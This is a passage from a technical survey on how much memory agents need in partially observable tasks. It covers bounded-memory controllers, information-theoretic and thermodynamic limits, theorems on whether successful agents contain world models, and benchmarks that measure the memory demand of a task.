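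The result changes if the agent has a clock that doesn't count toward its memory. Berg and colleagues describe an earlier algorithm by Cover that tests alternately for unbroken runs of 1s and of 0s, and adopts a value as its guess whenever a test for that value succeeds. If the bit is 1, a test for n 1s in a row succeeds with probability 0.6ⁿ, and a test for n 0s with probability 0.4ⁿ. When the required run length grows at a suitably slow rate, tests for the correct value succeed infinitely often but tests for the wrong value succeed only a finite number of times, so the guess eventually becomes correct and stays correct.

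This algorithm has four memory states, which record the current guess and whether the current run is unbroken. Koplowitz later showed that three are enough. However, the clock that sets the length of each run needs more and more memory over time.

Hellman and Cover also assume that the hidden bit never changes. Monte and Said (2010), in *Learning in Hidden Markov Models with Bounded Memory*, found that when it can change, the best symmetric rule may use no randomness. One likely reason is that an agent that rarely leaves an end state of its memory is slow to respond to a change.

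### The loss at a given number of bits

Kutay, Eryilmaz and Shroff (2026), in *Finite-Memory Control of POMDPs*, define a similar curve for any POMDP with discounted rewards. Let V* be the best expected total reward for an agent that remembers its full history, and V*(B) the best for an agent with at most 2^B memory states. The loss from having only B bits is

D(B) = V* − V*(B)

If D(B) is zero, B bits are enough to act optimally. The controllers may randomise. They may also change their rules over time, which gives them a clock that uses none of their B bits. D(B) can therefore be smaller than the loss for a controller with fixed rules.

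Since D(B) is hard to compute, Kutay and colleagues prove a lower bound on it. They look for situations in which N different beliefs call for N different actions, even after the agent has seen the current observation. They call such a set of beliefs a decision witness. If any other action costs at least η and the situation arises at step t with probability p, the loss is at least

γᵗ × η × p × (H − I − 1) / log₂ N

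or zero if this is negative. Here γ is the discount factor, H is the uncertainty in bits about which of the N beliefs applies, and I is the most that a B-bit memory could reveal about it.

The −1 makes the bound weak when N is small. In the T-maze, H is one bit, so the bound is zero for an agent with no memory, even though such an agent turns the wrong way half the time. Directly counting the cases that a memory can distinguish sometimes gives a stronger bound, as in Kutay and colleagues' main example.

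In that example, an object moves at random around a ring of K cells, and the agent earns 1 at each step for naming its cell. With probability q, the agent sees the cell. Otherwise it sees only how far the object has just moved, and has to add this to the position it remembers. An agent with 2^B memory states can then be right in at most 2^B out of K cases. If K is a multiple of 2^B,

D(B) = (1 − 2^B/K) × γ(1 − q) / (1 − γ)

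With 16 cells, q = 0.2 and γ = 0.95, the best possible total is 20. An agent with no memory loses 14.3 of that. With one, two, three and four bits of memory, the loss is 13.3, 11.4, 7.6 and 0, so the fourth bit recovers more than the first three together.

The controller that achieves this loss numbers the cells and uses its two bits to store the remainder when the object's cell number is divided by four. It can update the remainder exactly after any move, and it then guesses one of the four cells that share that remainder. If it instead stored which quarter of the ring the object was in, it couldn't tell after a move of one cell whether the object had crossed into the next quarter. Kutay and colleagues also consider sensors that sometimes fail, but in that case their upper and lower bounds don't generally match.

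### Building a controller for a fixed budget

Kutay and colleagues' method for designing controllers, RECAP, gives each memory state a representative belief. At each step, the controller:

1. updates its stored belief using the new observation
2. chooses an action with a standard planner
3. predicts how the action will change the belief
4. stores the nearest representative of the result

RECAP picks the representatives from beliefs that arise in simulated runs. It searches for a set that stays close to those beliefs, remains accurate after updates and leads to few serious mistakes in choosing actions.

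With two to four bits of memory, RECAP had the best average reward, or tied for it, on nine of 11 standard planning problems and came second on the other two. On five, it matched a planner with exact beliefs to two decimal places. On the hardest problem, with four bits, RECAP earned 0.60, while the planner with exact beliefs earned 2.08 and the other limited-memory methods earned at most 0.10. All the methods used the same planner, so the differences come from what they remembered. The comparison didn't include methods that search directly for the best controller.

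Kutay and colleagues also prove an upper bound on RECAP's loss, but it doesn't cover these tests. Before each update, RECAP mixes a fixed distribution into its stored belief so that no state has probability zero. With the 2 percent share used in the tests, the proof requires a discount factor below about 0.01, far lower than in ordinary planning problems.

### Windows, counts and fading traces

The simplest way to limit memory is to keep only the most recent observations and actions. *Provable Reinforcement Learning with a Short-Term Memory* (Efroni, Jin and colleagues, 2022) identifies a class of problems where this loses nothing. If the last w observations, together with the actions between them, always determine the hidden state, some policy based on that window is optimal. One example is a robot that can work out its velocity from successive camera images.

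Learning such a policy can still take many trials. With A possible actions and a window of w steps, some problems in this class require a number of trials that grows at least as fast as A^w. If there are four actions, each extra step in the window can quadruple the number of trials. Efroni and colleagues show that no learning method can avoid this worst case on every problem in the class. The number of trials their own method needs does not also depend on the number of possible observations, which can be enormous when the observations are images.

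A recursive summary, which the agent updates at each step, can make better use of the same number of bits. Kutay and colleagues prove this with an example in which each packet has a hidden label, 0 or 1. At each step, the agent sees the packet's age and a noisy reading of its label, and earns 1 for guessing the label correctly. New packets arrive at random times, and no packet lasts more than seven steps.

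With three bits, an agent can remember how many 1s it has seen since the packet arrived, which is enough to guess optimally. An agent that instead stores a window of the last three readings cannot tell 0000001 from 1110001, because both end in 001. The first contains one 1 and the second four, so the best guesses are different. Kutay and colleagues prove that the count is strictly better than the window for any budget of three bits or more, with the maximum age growing to match, but not by how much. In their tests on standard problems, the window was sometimes far worse. On one problem it scored −4.2, while all the other methods scored 14.7.

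Eberhard, Muehlebach and Vernade (2025), in *Partially Observable Reinforcement Learning with Memory Traces*, study a summary that doesn't have to be designed for a particular task. The agent keeps a running average z of its observations, with one number for each possible observation. After an observation y, the average becomes

λz + (1 − λ)y

where λ is between 0 and 1. Old observations fade but never disappear completely. Eberhard and colleagues prove that if λ is a fraction and no observation's code is a combination of the others', any two different finite histories leave different traces. The trace then contains the entire history, but only if the agent stores its numbers with unlimited precision.

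In practice, the trace's usefulness depends on how easily the agent can read an old observation from it. In a T-maze, the trace values for "north sign" and "south sign" differ by (1 − λ)λᵏ after k steps. After 100 steps, this difference is about 4 × 10⁻³¹ if λ is 0.5, but 0.0037 if λ is 0.99. Reading the larger difference takes about eight bits of precision, which is feasible but more than the single bit that the task requires.

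Eberhard and colleagues show that when λ is below one half, learning from traces is equivalent to learning from windows in both what the agent can represent and how much data it needs. The result assumes that the agent's estimates change only gradually as the trace changes. With larger λ, learning from traces takes much less data than learning from windows in some environments, including the T-maze. In their experiments, agents with traces learned to handle longer corridors than agents with windows.

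### When the memory predicts only approximately

The information states described in the previous section predict the next reward and the next information state as well as the full history does. A limited memory may make these predictions only approximately. Kutay and colleagues cite *Approximate Information State for Approximate Planning and Reinforcement Learning in Partially Observed Systems* (Subramanian, Sinha and colleagues, 2022) as part of the work on such memories.

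A bound on the resulting loss follows from adding up the errors. Suppose the memory's reward predictions are off by at most ε, and its predictions of its own next value put at most a share δ of the probability in the wrong place. Let R be the difference between the highest and lowest values that the agent assigns to its memory states. At each step, the first error changes the estimated value of a plan by at most ε and the second by at most γδR. With discounting, the total error is at most (ε + γδR) / (1 − γ). The agent may overestimate its chosen plan by this much and underestimate the best plan by as much again, so

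loss ≤ 2(ε + γδR) / (1 − γ)

The bound can be very loose. Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1 and γ is 0.95, so R is at most 20. If ε and δ are both 0.01, the bound allows a loss of 8 out of a possible 20.

The bound can also be large when a memory loses no reward. The two-state memory for the T-maze loses none, but any fixed probability it assigns to reaching the junction on the next step is off by at least one half somewhere in the corridor. With δ at one half, the bound is larger than any possible loss.

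### Memory as a noisy channel

Another approach limits how much information the memory carries instead of how many states it has. In information theory, a channel is anything that transmits a message, possibly with errors, and memory is a channel from an agent's past to its future. Rate-distortion theory gives the least information a channel must carry to keep the average loss below a chosen level.

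In the T-maze, suppose the agent may turn the wrong way with probability e. Its memory must then carry at least

1 − h(e) bits

about the sign, where h(e) is the entropy of a coin that lands heads with probability e. If e is 10 percent, this is 0.53 bits. A single agent would still need two memory states. It could reach exactly 0.53 bits by recording the sign wrongly one time in ten, but it would gain nothing unless carrying information were costly in itself.

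Fox's thesis, *Information-Theoretic Methods for Planning and Learning in Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (2016), applies this idea to agents that act repeatedly. The agent reads its memory as if through an extra sensor and writes to it as if through an extra motor. Fox can then treat an agent with memory as a memoryless agent that acts in a larger world and can pass only a limited amount of information from its inputs to its outputs at each step.

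This limit applies every time the agent rewrites its memory. Suppose the agent must carry the sign through ten rewrites, each with the same chance of flipping the bit. To keep the final error at 10 percent, each rewrite can flip the bit only about 1.1 percent of the time, so each must carry about 0.91 bits, more than the 0.53 bits from the single-use calculation.

Finding the best trade-off is difficult because what the agent should remember and how it should act depend on each other. Fox points out that information the agent ignores can't affect its actions, and that the agent has no reason to attend to information that doesn't affect them. An optimisation method can therefore get stuck on a policy that ignores a useful cue. The best policy may also alternate between several rules, which requires a clock, and an information limit may apply to the clock's signal too. Fox finds a more tractable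 solution for systems with linear dynamics, Gaussian noise and quadratic costs.

### Energy lost through missing memory

In one example from physics, the loss is energy. Suppose a device reads symbols from a tape and replaces them with random ones. By making the tape more disordered, the device can turn heat from its surroundings into work. It can gain at most kT ln 2 for each bit of entropy added, where k is Boltzmann's constant and T is the temperature, or about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules at room temperature.

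To collect all this energy, the device has to recognise whatever order the tape already has. Fiderer, Barth and colleagues (2025), in *Information Thermodynamics of Agents*, summarise earlier work by Boyd, Mandal and Crutchfield showing that only a device with a predictive memory can reach the limit. For a tape with two symbols, the greatest average work per symbol, in units of kT ln 2, is

1 − (uncertainty about the next symbol, given the device's memory)

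For the golden mean process, a device that remembers the last symbol gains 1 − 0.667, or 0.33, while a device without memory gains only 1 − 0.918, or 0.08. The loss, 0.25, is the excess entropy of the process.

The even process shows why the memory must match the structure of the tape. A device again gains 0.33 if its one binary switch records whether a pair of 1s is open. If the same switch stores the last symbol instead, 0.874 bits of uncertainty remain and the device gains only 0.13.

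### Agents that affect their own observations

The tape's symbols don't depend on what the device writes. Fiderer and colleagues extend the analysis to agents whose actions affect what they observe next. The average work per step, in the same units, is at most

H(action | memory) − H(observation | memory)

The first term is the uncertainty about the agent's latest action, given its memory, and the second is the uncertainty about the observation that follows. On a tape, the agent can maximize the first term by choosing random symbols and forgetting them, and minimize the second by predicting the tape. Fiderer and colleagues prove that, for any fixed memory size, the agents that gain the most work are exactly those that do both.

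When actions affect observations, the aims of prediction and efficiency can conflict. In one example from Fiderer and colleagues, action 0 always produces observation 0, and action 1 produces 0 or 1 with equal probability. An agent must remember its action to predict the observation as well as possible, but this makes the first term zero, so the agent can't gain any work. An agent that chooses both actions equally often and forgets them gains 0.19. The best agent chooses action 0 about 71 percent of the time, also forgets its choice, and gains 0.27. The researchers prove that no agent in this environment can be both as predictive and as efficient as possible, whatever its memory size.

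In one version of the golden mean process, actions partly control the next symbol. In numerical searches on this version, the best agents with two memory states remembered only some of what would help them predict. Allowing three or four states brought no improvement.

These theorems depend on strong idealisations. They assume that the agent operates at a single temperature, that its memory states all have the same energy, and that its control equipment returns to its original condition after each step. They also assume that the agent already knows how the environment behaves and that storing this knowledge takes no energy. The results are long-run averages, and a physical device could approach the limits only in principle. Fiderer and colleagues note that even the most advanced supercomputers are much less efficient than ribosomes, which use up to about ten times the theoretical minimum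 energy. The energy lost through poorly matched memory is therefore a tiny part of the energy that present computers use.

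## Must a successful agent contain a model of its environment?

If a task demands one bit of memory, the agent needs at least two internal states, but this doesn't establish what those states are like or whether they amount to a model of the environment. Several theorems draw conclusions about an agent's internal structure from its success at a task. Their conclusions differ partly because they use different definitions of "model". *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) notes that "world model" now covers predictors of an environment's dynamics, video generators and learned simulators. Here the term means an internal structure from which one can work out how the environment responds to actions.

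### The good regulator theorem

In *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model*, Conant and Ashby (1970) wanted to change model-making "from optional to compulsory". In their set-up, a system is in some state, a regulator takes an action, and the state and action together determine an outcome. The regulator is optimal if it minimizes the entropy of the outcomes.

Suppose that in one state of the system, the regulator sometimes takes an action that leads to outcome 1 and sometimes one that leads to outcome 2. If it instead chose whichever outcome is more common overall more often, the outcomes would be less evenly spread and their entropy would be lower, so the regulator was not optimal. An optimal regulator therefore always produces the same outcome in a given state. If several actions produce that outcome, the simplest optimal regulator uses only one of them, so its action is a function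 of the system's state. Conant and Ashby call such a function a model.

This is much weaker than the title suggests. If the goal in a T-maze were always to the north, the simplest optimal regulator would always turn north. It would count as a model of the maze because a constant action is still a function of the state. Conant and Ashby also acknowledge that some optimal regulators are not models even in this sense, although they consider those unnecessarily complex. Low entropy is also not the same as success in the ordinary sense. If the goal could be on either side, an agent that always turned the wrong way would have perfectly predictable outcomes, so it would regulate the maze as well as one that always turned the right way.

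The most important gap for the question of memory is that the proof lets the regulator respond directly to the system's state, so the regulator never has to remember anything.

### A task that the agent doesn't know yet

Wentworth (2021), in *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem*, begins to repair the argument by replacing the goal of low entropy with high expected utility and letting the regulator see only some data about the state. The best action then depends only on the probabilities of the states given the data, so the simplest optimal regulator behaves as if it had calculated those probabilities. *A Generalization of the Good Regulator Theorem* also covers outcomes with a random element. But a regulator that behaves this way may just be using a table that lists an action for every possible input.

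Wentworth's main repair adds a delay. The regulator receives some data, stores a summary of it, and later receives a second piece of data that determines which task it faces. It then has to act using only the summary and the second piece of data. He assumes that

- the regulator's decisions are optimal
- it has to store information between the two rounds
- the summary contains as little information as optimal decisions allow
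- the possible tasks are varied enough that, for any two different sets of probabilities, at least one task has a different best action

The smallest summary merges histories that give the same probabilities, because they require the same action in every task. It has to separate any two histories that give different probabilities, since some task requires different actions after them. The summary therefore has exactly one value for each set of probabilities, and in that sense it is a belief about the state.

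In the tiger problem, the amount of memory an agent needs depends on the range of tasks it may face. An agent that listens ten times and then guesses which door hides the tiger needs only two memory states, one for each guess. Suppose it may instead be offered a ticket that pays 1 if the tiger is on the left, at a price it will learn only later. At a price of 0.90, an agent whose belief in "left" is 0.97 should buy the ticket, and one whose belief is 0.85 should not. If any price is possible, the agent needs a separate memory state for each of the 11 beliefs that ten sounds can produce.

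Wentworth's result doesn't specify how the agent encodes its belief. The agent could store it as a probability or as the number of sounds from the left. In the second case, the memory doesn't include the fact that each sound is right 85 percent of the time, although the rule for buying tickets has to take it into account. The memory holds a belief about where the tiger is, not a model of how listening works.

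Without the requirement that the summary be minimal, the agent must still separate different beliefs, but it may also store any amount of irrelevant detail. The theorem also assumes that the summary is written only once, so it doesn't cover cases like Ivanov's four-state counter, which keeps a useless distinction because it has to apply the same update rule at every step.

### Copying a disturbance

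In control theory, Francis and Wonham's internal model principle (1976) states that a controller for a linear system must copy part of its environment's dynamics if it has to eventually cancel a disturbance completely, and still do so when the system's parameters change slightly.

A car's cruise control must hold a set speed on a hill of unknown steepness. At that speed the error is zero, so a controller that responded only to the current error would add no throttle, and the car would slow down. The controller therefore needs an internal quantity that changes while there is an error and stays constant while there is none. The slope stays constant too, so the controller contains a copy of the rule that the disturbance follows. If the road rose and fell in a regular wave, the controller would need an internal oscillator with the same frequency.

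When the error is zero, it gives the controller no information, yet the controller must keep producing the signal that cancels the disturbance. It therefore has to generate that signal itself. This requires it to copy only the disturbance, not the engine or the rest of the car. If a small error is acceptable, the controller may not need even that copy, because responding strongly to the current error can keep the speed close to its target.

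### Beliefs that an observer can attribute

Some simple robots and simulated creatures do their tasks with no apparent model. Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, prove a theorem that covers them too. In their setting, the agent and its environment are deterministic, and an observer decides which combinations of agent state and environment state count as good. The agent is a good regulator if there is a non-empty set of good combinations that the agent and environment never leave once they are in it.

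The observer can turn any such set into beliefs. For each state of the agent, the observer lists the environment states that occur with it in the set, and reads the list as what the agent considers possible. Because the set is closed, the agent's next list includes every state the environment could have changed to, given what the agent did and then sensed. The lists therefore change as a careful reasoner's beliefs would, except that they may become vaguer than necessary. Conversely, if the lists change in this way and contain only good combinations, the agent is a good regulator.

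In the four-state version of the T-maze controller, for example, the action depends only on the internal state. For the state "walking, north", the observer's list can contain every corridor cell with the goal to the north. The attributed belief is then right about the goal but doesn't specify the position in the corridor, which the controller doesn't need.

Virgo and colleagues point out that the theorem also applies to a doorstop, which has only one state, so its "belief" about the door never changes. A detective who eliminates suspects has beliefs that change with every clue. Both have a model in the theorem's sense, so having one is no evidence of complex internal structure. An agent with k memory states can have at most k different beliefs under any one interpretation. But the same agent can usually be interpreted in many ways, and Virgo and colleagues stress that the observer, not the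 agent, chooses the interpretation.

### Extracting a world model from an agent's choices

*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) starts from a much stronger kind of success, in which the agent can pursue many different goals. It shows how to calculate the environment's transition probabilities from the agent's choices.

The proof assumes that the agent sees the full state of the environment and that its policy involves no randomness. The environment has finitely many states and at least two actions, its rules never change, and every state is reachable from every other. A goal can be a sequence of steps, such as "reach the kitchen, then turn on the dishwasher", or a choice between several sequences. A goal's depth is the number of steps in its longest sequence. An agent has failure rate δ up to depth n if, for every goal of at most that depth, its chance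 of success is at least (1 − δ) times the best possible chance.

To find out how often action a in state s leads to state s′, someone can give the agent a goal with two alternatives. In both, the agent has to return to s and take action a ten times. One succeeds if the action leads to s′ at most r times, and the other if it leads there more than r times. The agent's first action commits it to one of them.

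If the true probability is 0.3, there is a 38 percent chance of at most two transitions to s′ and a 65 percent chance of at most three. An optimal agent therefore chooses "more than r" when r is 2 and "at most r" when r is 3. The switch shows that the probability is between about 0.26 and 0.35. With 100 attempts, the range narrows to about 0.296 to 0.306. An agent that sometimes fails may switch at the wrong point, but not too far from the right one. For a true probability P, Richens and colleagues prove that

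error ≤ √(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

For a probability of 0.5, this gives the following limits:

| Goal depth | Failure rate 0% | Failure rate 50% | Failure rate 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | 0.22 | 0.32 | 0.71 |
| 101 | 0.07 | 0.10 | 0.22 |
| 1,001 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.07 |

Even an agent with a high failure rate must therefore have an accurate model if its goals are deep enough. Rare events are an exception. For a transition with probability 0.001, a perfect agent's model at depth 101 could still be off by 0.0045, more than four times the true probability.

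The theorem does not apply to an agent with only immediate goals. If such an agent has to reach a certain state on the next step and chooses action a over action b, its choice shows that a is at least as likely to work, but not whether the chance that a works is 0.9 or 0.1. Richens and colleagues prove that the choices of such an agent put no useful limit on any individual transition probability. Deeper goals are informative because they can set a threshold, such as "at most three times in ten", and the agent's choice shows whether the probability is probably above or below it.

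They also tested the method in a random environment with 20 states and five actions. Agents trained on more data could handle deeper goals, and the average error of the extracted model fell roughly in proportion to 1/√n. Every agent failed completely at some goals, which violates the theorem's assumption, so the method can work in cases the proof doesn't cover.

Richens and colleagues say that the agent's policy contains the information in a world model, but that this doesn't show the agent uses it to plan. The agent's knowledge of the transition probabilities is part of its fixed policy, which for a neural network means its weights. It sees the full state, so it needs to remember only its progress towards the goal. The theorem therefore doesn't apply to what an agent must remember from step to step when part of the state is hidden.

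### When part of the state is hidden

*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the result to agents that choose at random and to environments they see only in part. For agents that choose at random, the result requires a failure rate below one half, because an agent that tossed a coin between the two alternatives would succeed at least half as often as the best agent, yet its choices would reveal nothing about the environment.

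The extension to partial observation holds even if every state looks the same to the agent, because the goals refer to the hidden states themselves. After the first action, moving at random is optimal, since the agent will eventually make all the required attempts and there is no time limit. The agent has to know which alternative is more likely, but it never has to remember an observation. Cifuentes notes that if the goals referred to observations instead, an agent in a world where every state looked the same could be optimal without knowing any transition probabilities.

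*What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (Yamin, Deka and colleagues, 2026) deals directly with memory, in environments that look the same at some point but require different actions there. The T-maze shows how the proof works. Suppose an agent turns the wrong way at most 10 percent of the time, whichever way the sign pointed. It then turns north at least 90 percent of the time after a north sign and at most 10 percent of the time after a south sign. The view at the junction is the same in both cases, so the difference must come from memory. The distributions of memory states after the two signs must therefore differ by at least 0.8 in total variation, a measure that is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions with no overlap. Someone who could see the memory state and knew how to interpret it could name the sign correctly at least 90 percent of the time.

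Yamin and colleagues tested this at a fork where the "up" and "down" actions were swapped in half of the environments. Agents with memory but no label for the environment succeeded 75 to 88 percent of the time, compared with 19 percent for a memoryless agent. Once the agents with memory had tried one arm of the fork and come back, a simple classifier could detect with at least 97 percent accuracy, from their internal states, whether the actions were swapped.

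A second theorem by Yamin and colleagues derives a model of the dynamics from separate memory states, but it also assumes that the memory contains enough information to estimate the value of every action for a set of test goals. Each goal depends only on the next state. If an action has a value of 0.7 for the goal "be in cell 5 next", it leads to cell 5 with probability 0.7. The assumption already includes most of the model that the theorem recovers.

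### How much of a belief the tasks can reveal

*What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) measures how much success an agent loses by merging histories, that is, by storing different histories as the same memory state. Suppose one agent has heard the tiger twice on the left and then once on the right, and another has heard it only once, on the right. The last sound is the same, but the probability that the tiger is on the left is 0.85 for the first agent and 0.15 for the second. If both histories led to the same memory state, bets on the tiger's position would succeed half the time on average, however the agent chose. The best possible rate is 85 percent, so merging loses 41 percent of the achievable success. An agent that loses less than this on average, over such pairs of histories and bets, can't be merging every pair.

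But beliefs of 0.85 and 0.97 call for the same bet, so an agent can merge them and still choose correctly. Nayebi proves that even perfect choices between such bets don't generally reveal the underlying probabilities. To recover them, one has to make the agent choose between the same bet and lotteries with different chances of winning, much as the tiger's ticket could have different prices. If the agent chooses perfectly with ten lotteries whose chances are evenly spaced, its choices reveal each probability to within 0.05.

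The bets in these theorems can raise control demand to the level of predictive demand. Two histories in different causal states give different probabilities for some future test. If a lottery's chance of winning lies between those probabilities, the test is the better bet after one history and the lottery is the better bet after the other. An agent that must be ready for every such bet therefore has to distinguish all the causal states, just as full prediction requires.

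### Any code will do

None of these results determines how an agent must store the distinctions it needs. Suppose a T-maze agent stores the sign as a 0 or a 1 but reverses the bit at every step. If the corridor always takes ten steps, the reversals cancel out by the time the agent reaches the junction, and it turns correctly. It uses exactly one bit, as the task requires. But over the whole corridor, each value of the bit occurs equally often with either sign, so someone who didn't know the step number would learn nothing about the sign from the bit.

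An agent that predicts the maze perfectly has even more freedom in how it encodes states. It could number the 20 causal states of a ten-cell corridor in about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ ways, all using the same number of bits. In nearly all of these codes, neighbouring cells don't have neighbouring numbers, and no part of the number represents the sign. A bound on memory therefore implies that certain internal states must be distinguishable, but not that they form an easily readable map. Finding out whether trained networks use readable codes requires experiments that examine their internal states.

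Renumbering preserves some structure. If state 4 always follows state 7 after a step forward, then under any other numbering the new label for 4 follows the new label for 7. Nayebi proves that two agents that succeed at the same family of bets have matching memories up to renumbering, but only if neither makes distinctions that the bets don't require. A network with spare capacity can make such unneeded distinctions.

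Methods that rely on an agent's choices don't use its internal states, so they recover a probability in the same way whether the agent stores it as a number, a count or a scrambled pattern. But they require an agent that will accept arbitrary goals and pursue them competently, and they can't show where it keeps the information.

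## How can the memory demand of a task be measured in practice?

Finding an environment's causal states requires the probability of every possible future after every possible history. This is manageable for a T-maze but not for a realistic task. With four actions and two possible observations, there are about a billion histories of ten steps. In one version of Battleship, an agent fires at the squares of a 10 × 10 grid to sink hidden ships. *Mitigating Partial Observability in Sequential Decision Processes via the Lambda Discrepancy* (Allen, Kirtland and colleagues, 2024) puts the game's number of states at about 2¹⁰⁰, without counting the possible positions of the ships. A computer that visited a billion of these states per second would need about 40 trillion years to visit them all. A robot's camera hardly ever produces the same image twice, so nobody can estimate the probabilities by counting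 how often each history recurs. Control demand is no easier to find, because the best achievable reward is also hard to compute.

Researchers therefore measure something simpler, such as the number of past observations an agent needs or the reward it loses without them.

### Counting the observations an agent must keep

Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *RMBench*, define the Task Memory Complexity (TMC) of a task as the fewest past observations that an optimal policy must retain. Let μₖ be a rule that picks k past observations from the history h. Then

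TMC = the smallest k for which some rule μₖ and some policy π(action | current observation, μₖ(h), goal) are optimal

The count refers to meaningful events, such as a failed attempt, rather than to single camera frames. In practice, people estimate it by hand:

1. List the points where the current view leaves more than one action open.
2. For each point, find the past observations that settle the choice.
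3. Discard the redundant ones and count the rest.

In one task, a robot moves a block from its pad to the centre of the table, presses a button and returns the block to its original pad. Only the last step depends on the past, and one earlier view of the table is enough to show which pad to use, so the TMC is 1. The robot would need no memory if someone told it what to do at each stage. Chen and colleagues exclude such instructions because they would make any long task look memory-free once it was cut into short steps.

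Their benchmark has nine simulated tasks for a two-armed robot. They tested eight policies on it, including their own, Mem-0, which has several memory components. Each policy learned from 50 demonstrations per task and then made 100 attempts.

| Task | What the robot has to do | TMC | Success of Mem-0 | Best of the other seven |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Observe and Pick Up | Pick the object that matches one now hidden | 1 | 4% | 9% |
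| Rearrange Blocks | Move one block away, press a button, move another in | 1 | 89% | 29% |
| Put Back Block | Return a block to its original pad | 1 | 90% | 50% |
| Swap Blocks | Swap two blocks using an empty pad | 1 | 67% | 24% |
| Swap T | Swap the positions and angles of two T-shaped blocks | 1 | 14% | 20% |
| Battery Try | Try ways of inserting two batteries until one works | 2 or more | 28% | 27% |
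| Blocks Ranking Try | Try orders of coloured blocks until one is right | 2 or more | 18% | 37% |
| Cover Blocks | Cover the blocks, then uncover them by colour | 2 or more | 68% | 40% |
| Press Button | Press two buttons as often as the digits shown indicate | 2 or more | 0% | 0% |

Mem-0 averaged 53 percent on the tasks that need one item and 29 percent on those that need several. The five policies without explicit memory averaged about 8 percent on the first group and 7 percent on the second, and the strongest of the other memory-based policies scored 19 to 20 percent on both. Mem-0's lower score on the second group therefore doesn't show that memory made those tasks harder.

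Many failures were unrelated to memory. In Observe and Pick Up, the policies confused similar objects, and in Press Button, a press barely changed the camera image. Mem-0 splits the tasks in the second group into subtasks, and it often misjudged when a subtask had ended. When the simulator signaled the end of each subtask, Mem-0's average on that group rose from 29 to 45 percent with the same memory.

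Removing parts of Mem-0's memory gives better evidence that the labels are right. Mem-0's success rate on Put Back Block fell from 90 to 35 percent without its stored view of the starting position, and its average on the second group fell from 29 to 5 percent without its record of completed subtasks.

To check whether other people would assign the same labels, Chen and colleagues gave their written instructions to ten people who had not read the paper. On average, their labels matched the designers' on 96 percent of the tasks, and the lowest individual score was 80 percent. The method also produced a label for each of 50 tasks from two collections of real robot recordings. Chen and colleagues caution that the agreement shows how consistently new people apply the instructions, not whether the labels are correct. They don't report where people disagreed, so the disagreements may be mostly about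 whether a task involves one item or several, which they consider the hardest judgement.

TMC counts items, not bits. Remembering which of four pads a block came from takes 2 bits, and remembering the angle of a T-shaped block to the nearest degree takes about 8.5 bits, but each counts as one item. Conversely, nine button presses are nine events, but a counter from 0 to 9 needs only 3.3 bits.

The formula can also give a lower number than the procedure by hand, because the rule μₖ has access to the whole history each time it selects a past observation. Suppose an agent watches a series of coin flips and must then say whether the number of heads was odd or even. The rule could select a head if the number was odd and a tail if it was even, so one past observation is enough for any number of flips, as long as both heads and tails have come up. Someone working by hand would count every flip,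 because each one affects the answer. The agent itself needs only one bit of memory, which it reverses at each head.

### Measuring how far back the information lies

Cherepanov and colleagues measure the look-back of a task with the correlation horizon. For an event and a later decision that depends on it, this is

ξ = time of the decision − time the event begins − duration of the event + 1

Suppose the T-maze agent sees the sign at step 0 and turns at step 10. If a momentary event counts as having zero duration, the horizon is 11. A task can contain several such pairs of events and decisions, so it can have several horizons.

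The horizon is mainly useful for designing experiments. Suppose an agent has an input window of K steps. If K is smaller than the shortest horizon, every event has left the window by the time the agent needs it, so the task tests only whether the agent can store information elsewhere. If K is at least as large as the longest horizon, the task tests only how well the agent uses its window. For values of K in between, the task tests both abilities together.

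Cherepanov and colleagues show how this can mislead. They took a transformer that cannot remember anything outside its window and trained it to navigate a maze with a clue near the start. When the horizon was always 22, the agent succeeded with a window of 22 steps and failed with a window of 14. When the horizon varied between 7 and 22, it succeeded almost every time with either window, which would wrongly suggest that it could remember events outside the shorter one. They attribute this to the mazes with shorter corridors, where the clue is still inside the window. That may not be the full explanation, because an agent that guessed whenever the clue had left its window would succeed only about 75 percent of the time if all the horizons were equally common.

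Like TMC, the horizon requires someone to identify the relevant events by hand, and like any measure of look-back, it doesn't count bits.

### Comparing agents that know more and less

A different approach is to give agents different amounts of information and compare their rewards. Tao and colleagues call a task memory-improvable if agents with more information about the state do better than agents with less, other things being roughly equal. They illustrate this with three versions of Battleship:

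- The agent sees only whether its last shot hit.
- The agent sees a grid of all its past hits and misses.
- The agent also sees where the ships are.

The second version provides what a perfect memory would, so the gap between the first two shows how much an agent could gain by remembering. In the third version, the agent sees the ships, which is more information than any memory could provide. The ships occupy 14 squares, so this agent needs only 14 shots, while an agent with a perfect record of its shots still has to search. Comparing the first version with the third would therefore exaggerate the value of memory.

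Tao and colleagues built POBAX, a collection of tasks that includes Battleship, mazes and simulated robots. On every task, agents with the additional information did better than memoryless agents without it. Three kinds of agents with memory scored between the two, as one would expect if they were recovering part of the missing information.

However, such a gap can have other causes. Tao and colleagues also examined control tasks in which a simulated robot's positions or velocities are masked. In most cases, a recurrent network that received the masked observations outperformed a memoryless network that received the full state. More information can't lower the best achievable reward, so the difference must come from how well each type of network learned. The results also changed with the width of the network and the number of simulations running in parallel.

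Even in POBAX, the comparison sometimes measures more than the effect of information. In RockSample, a rover has to test rocks from a distance and collect the good ones. POBAX used a recurrent network even for the agent that received a complete record of its tests, because this network learned better, so the gap between that agent and the memoryless one reflects both the record and the network.

Finding no gap can also be misleading. Results from an earlier benchmark implied that memory doesn't help in Battleship, where an agent without it can't tell which squares it has already tried. Tao and colleagues attribute this result to differences in testing methods and training settings.

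*Probing Dec-POMDP Reasoning in Cooperative MARL* (2026) applies a similar comparison to teams of cooperating agents. Because hidden information may be irrelevant to the task, or redundant given what the agents can see, its test requires that recurrent networks earn significantly more reward than memoryless ones under matched training, and that the history influences their actions. This test doesn't need access to the hidden state. But the results on masked control show that recurrent networks can have other advantages, and the second condition, like the measure in *Quantifying Memory Use in Reinforcement Learning with Temporal Range* (2025), describes the trained policy rather than the task.

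### Detecting hidden state from two value estimates

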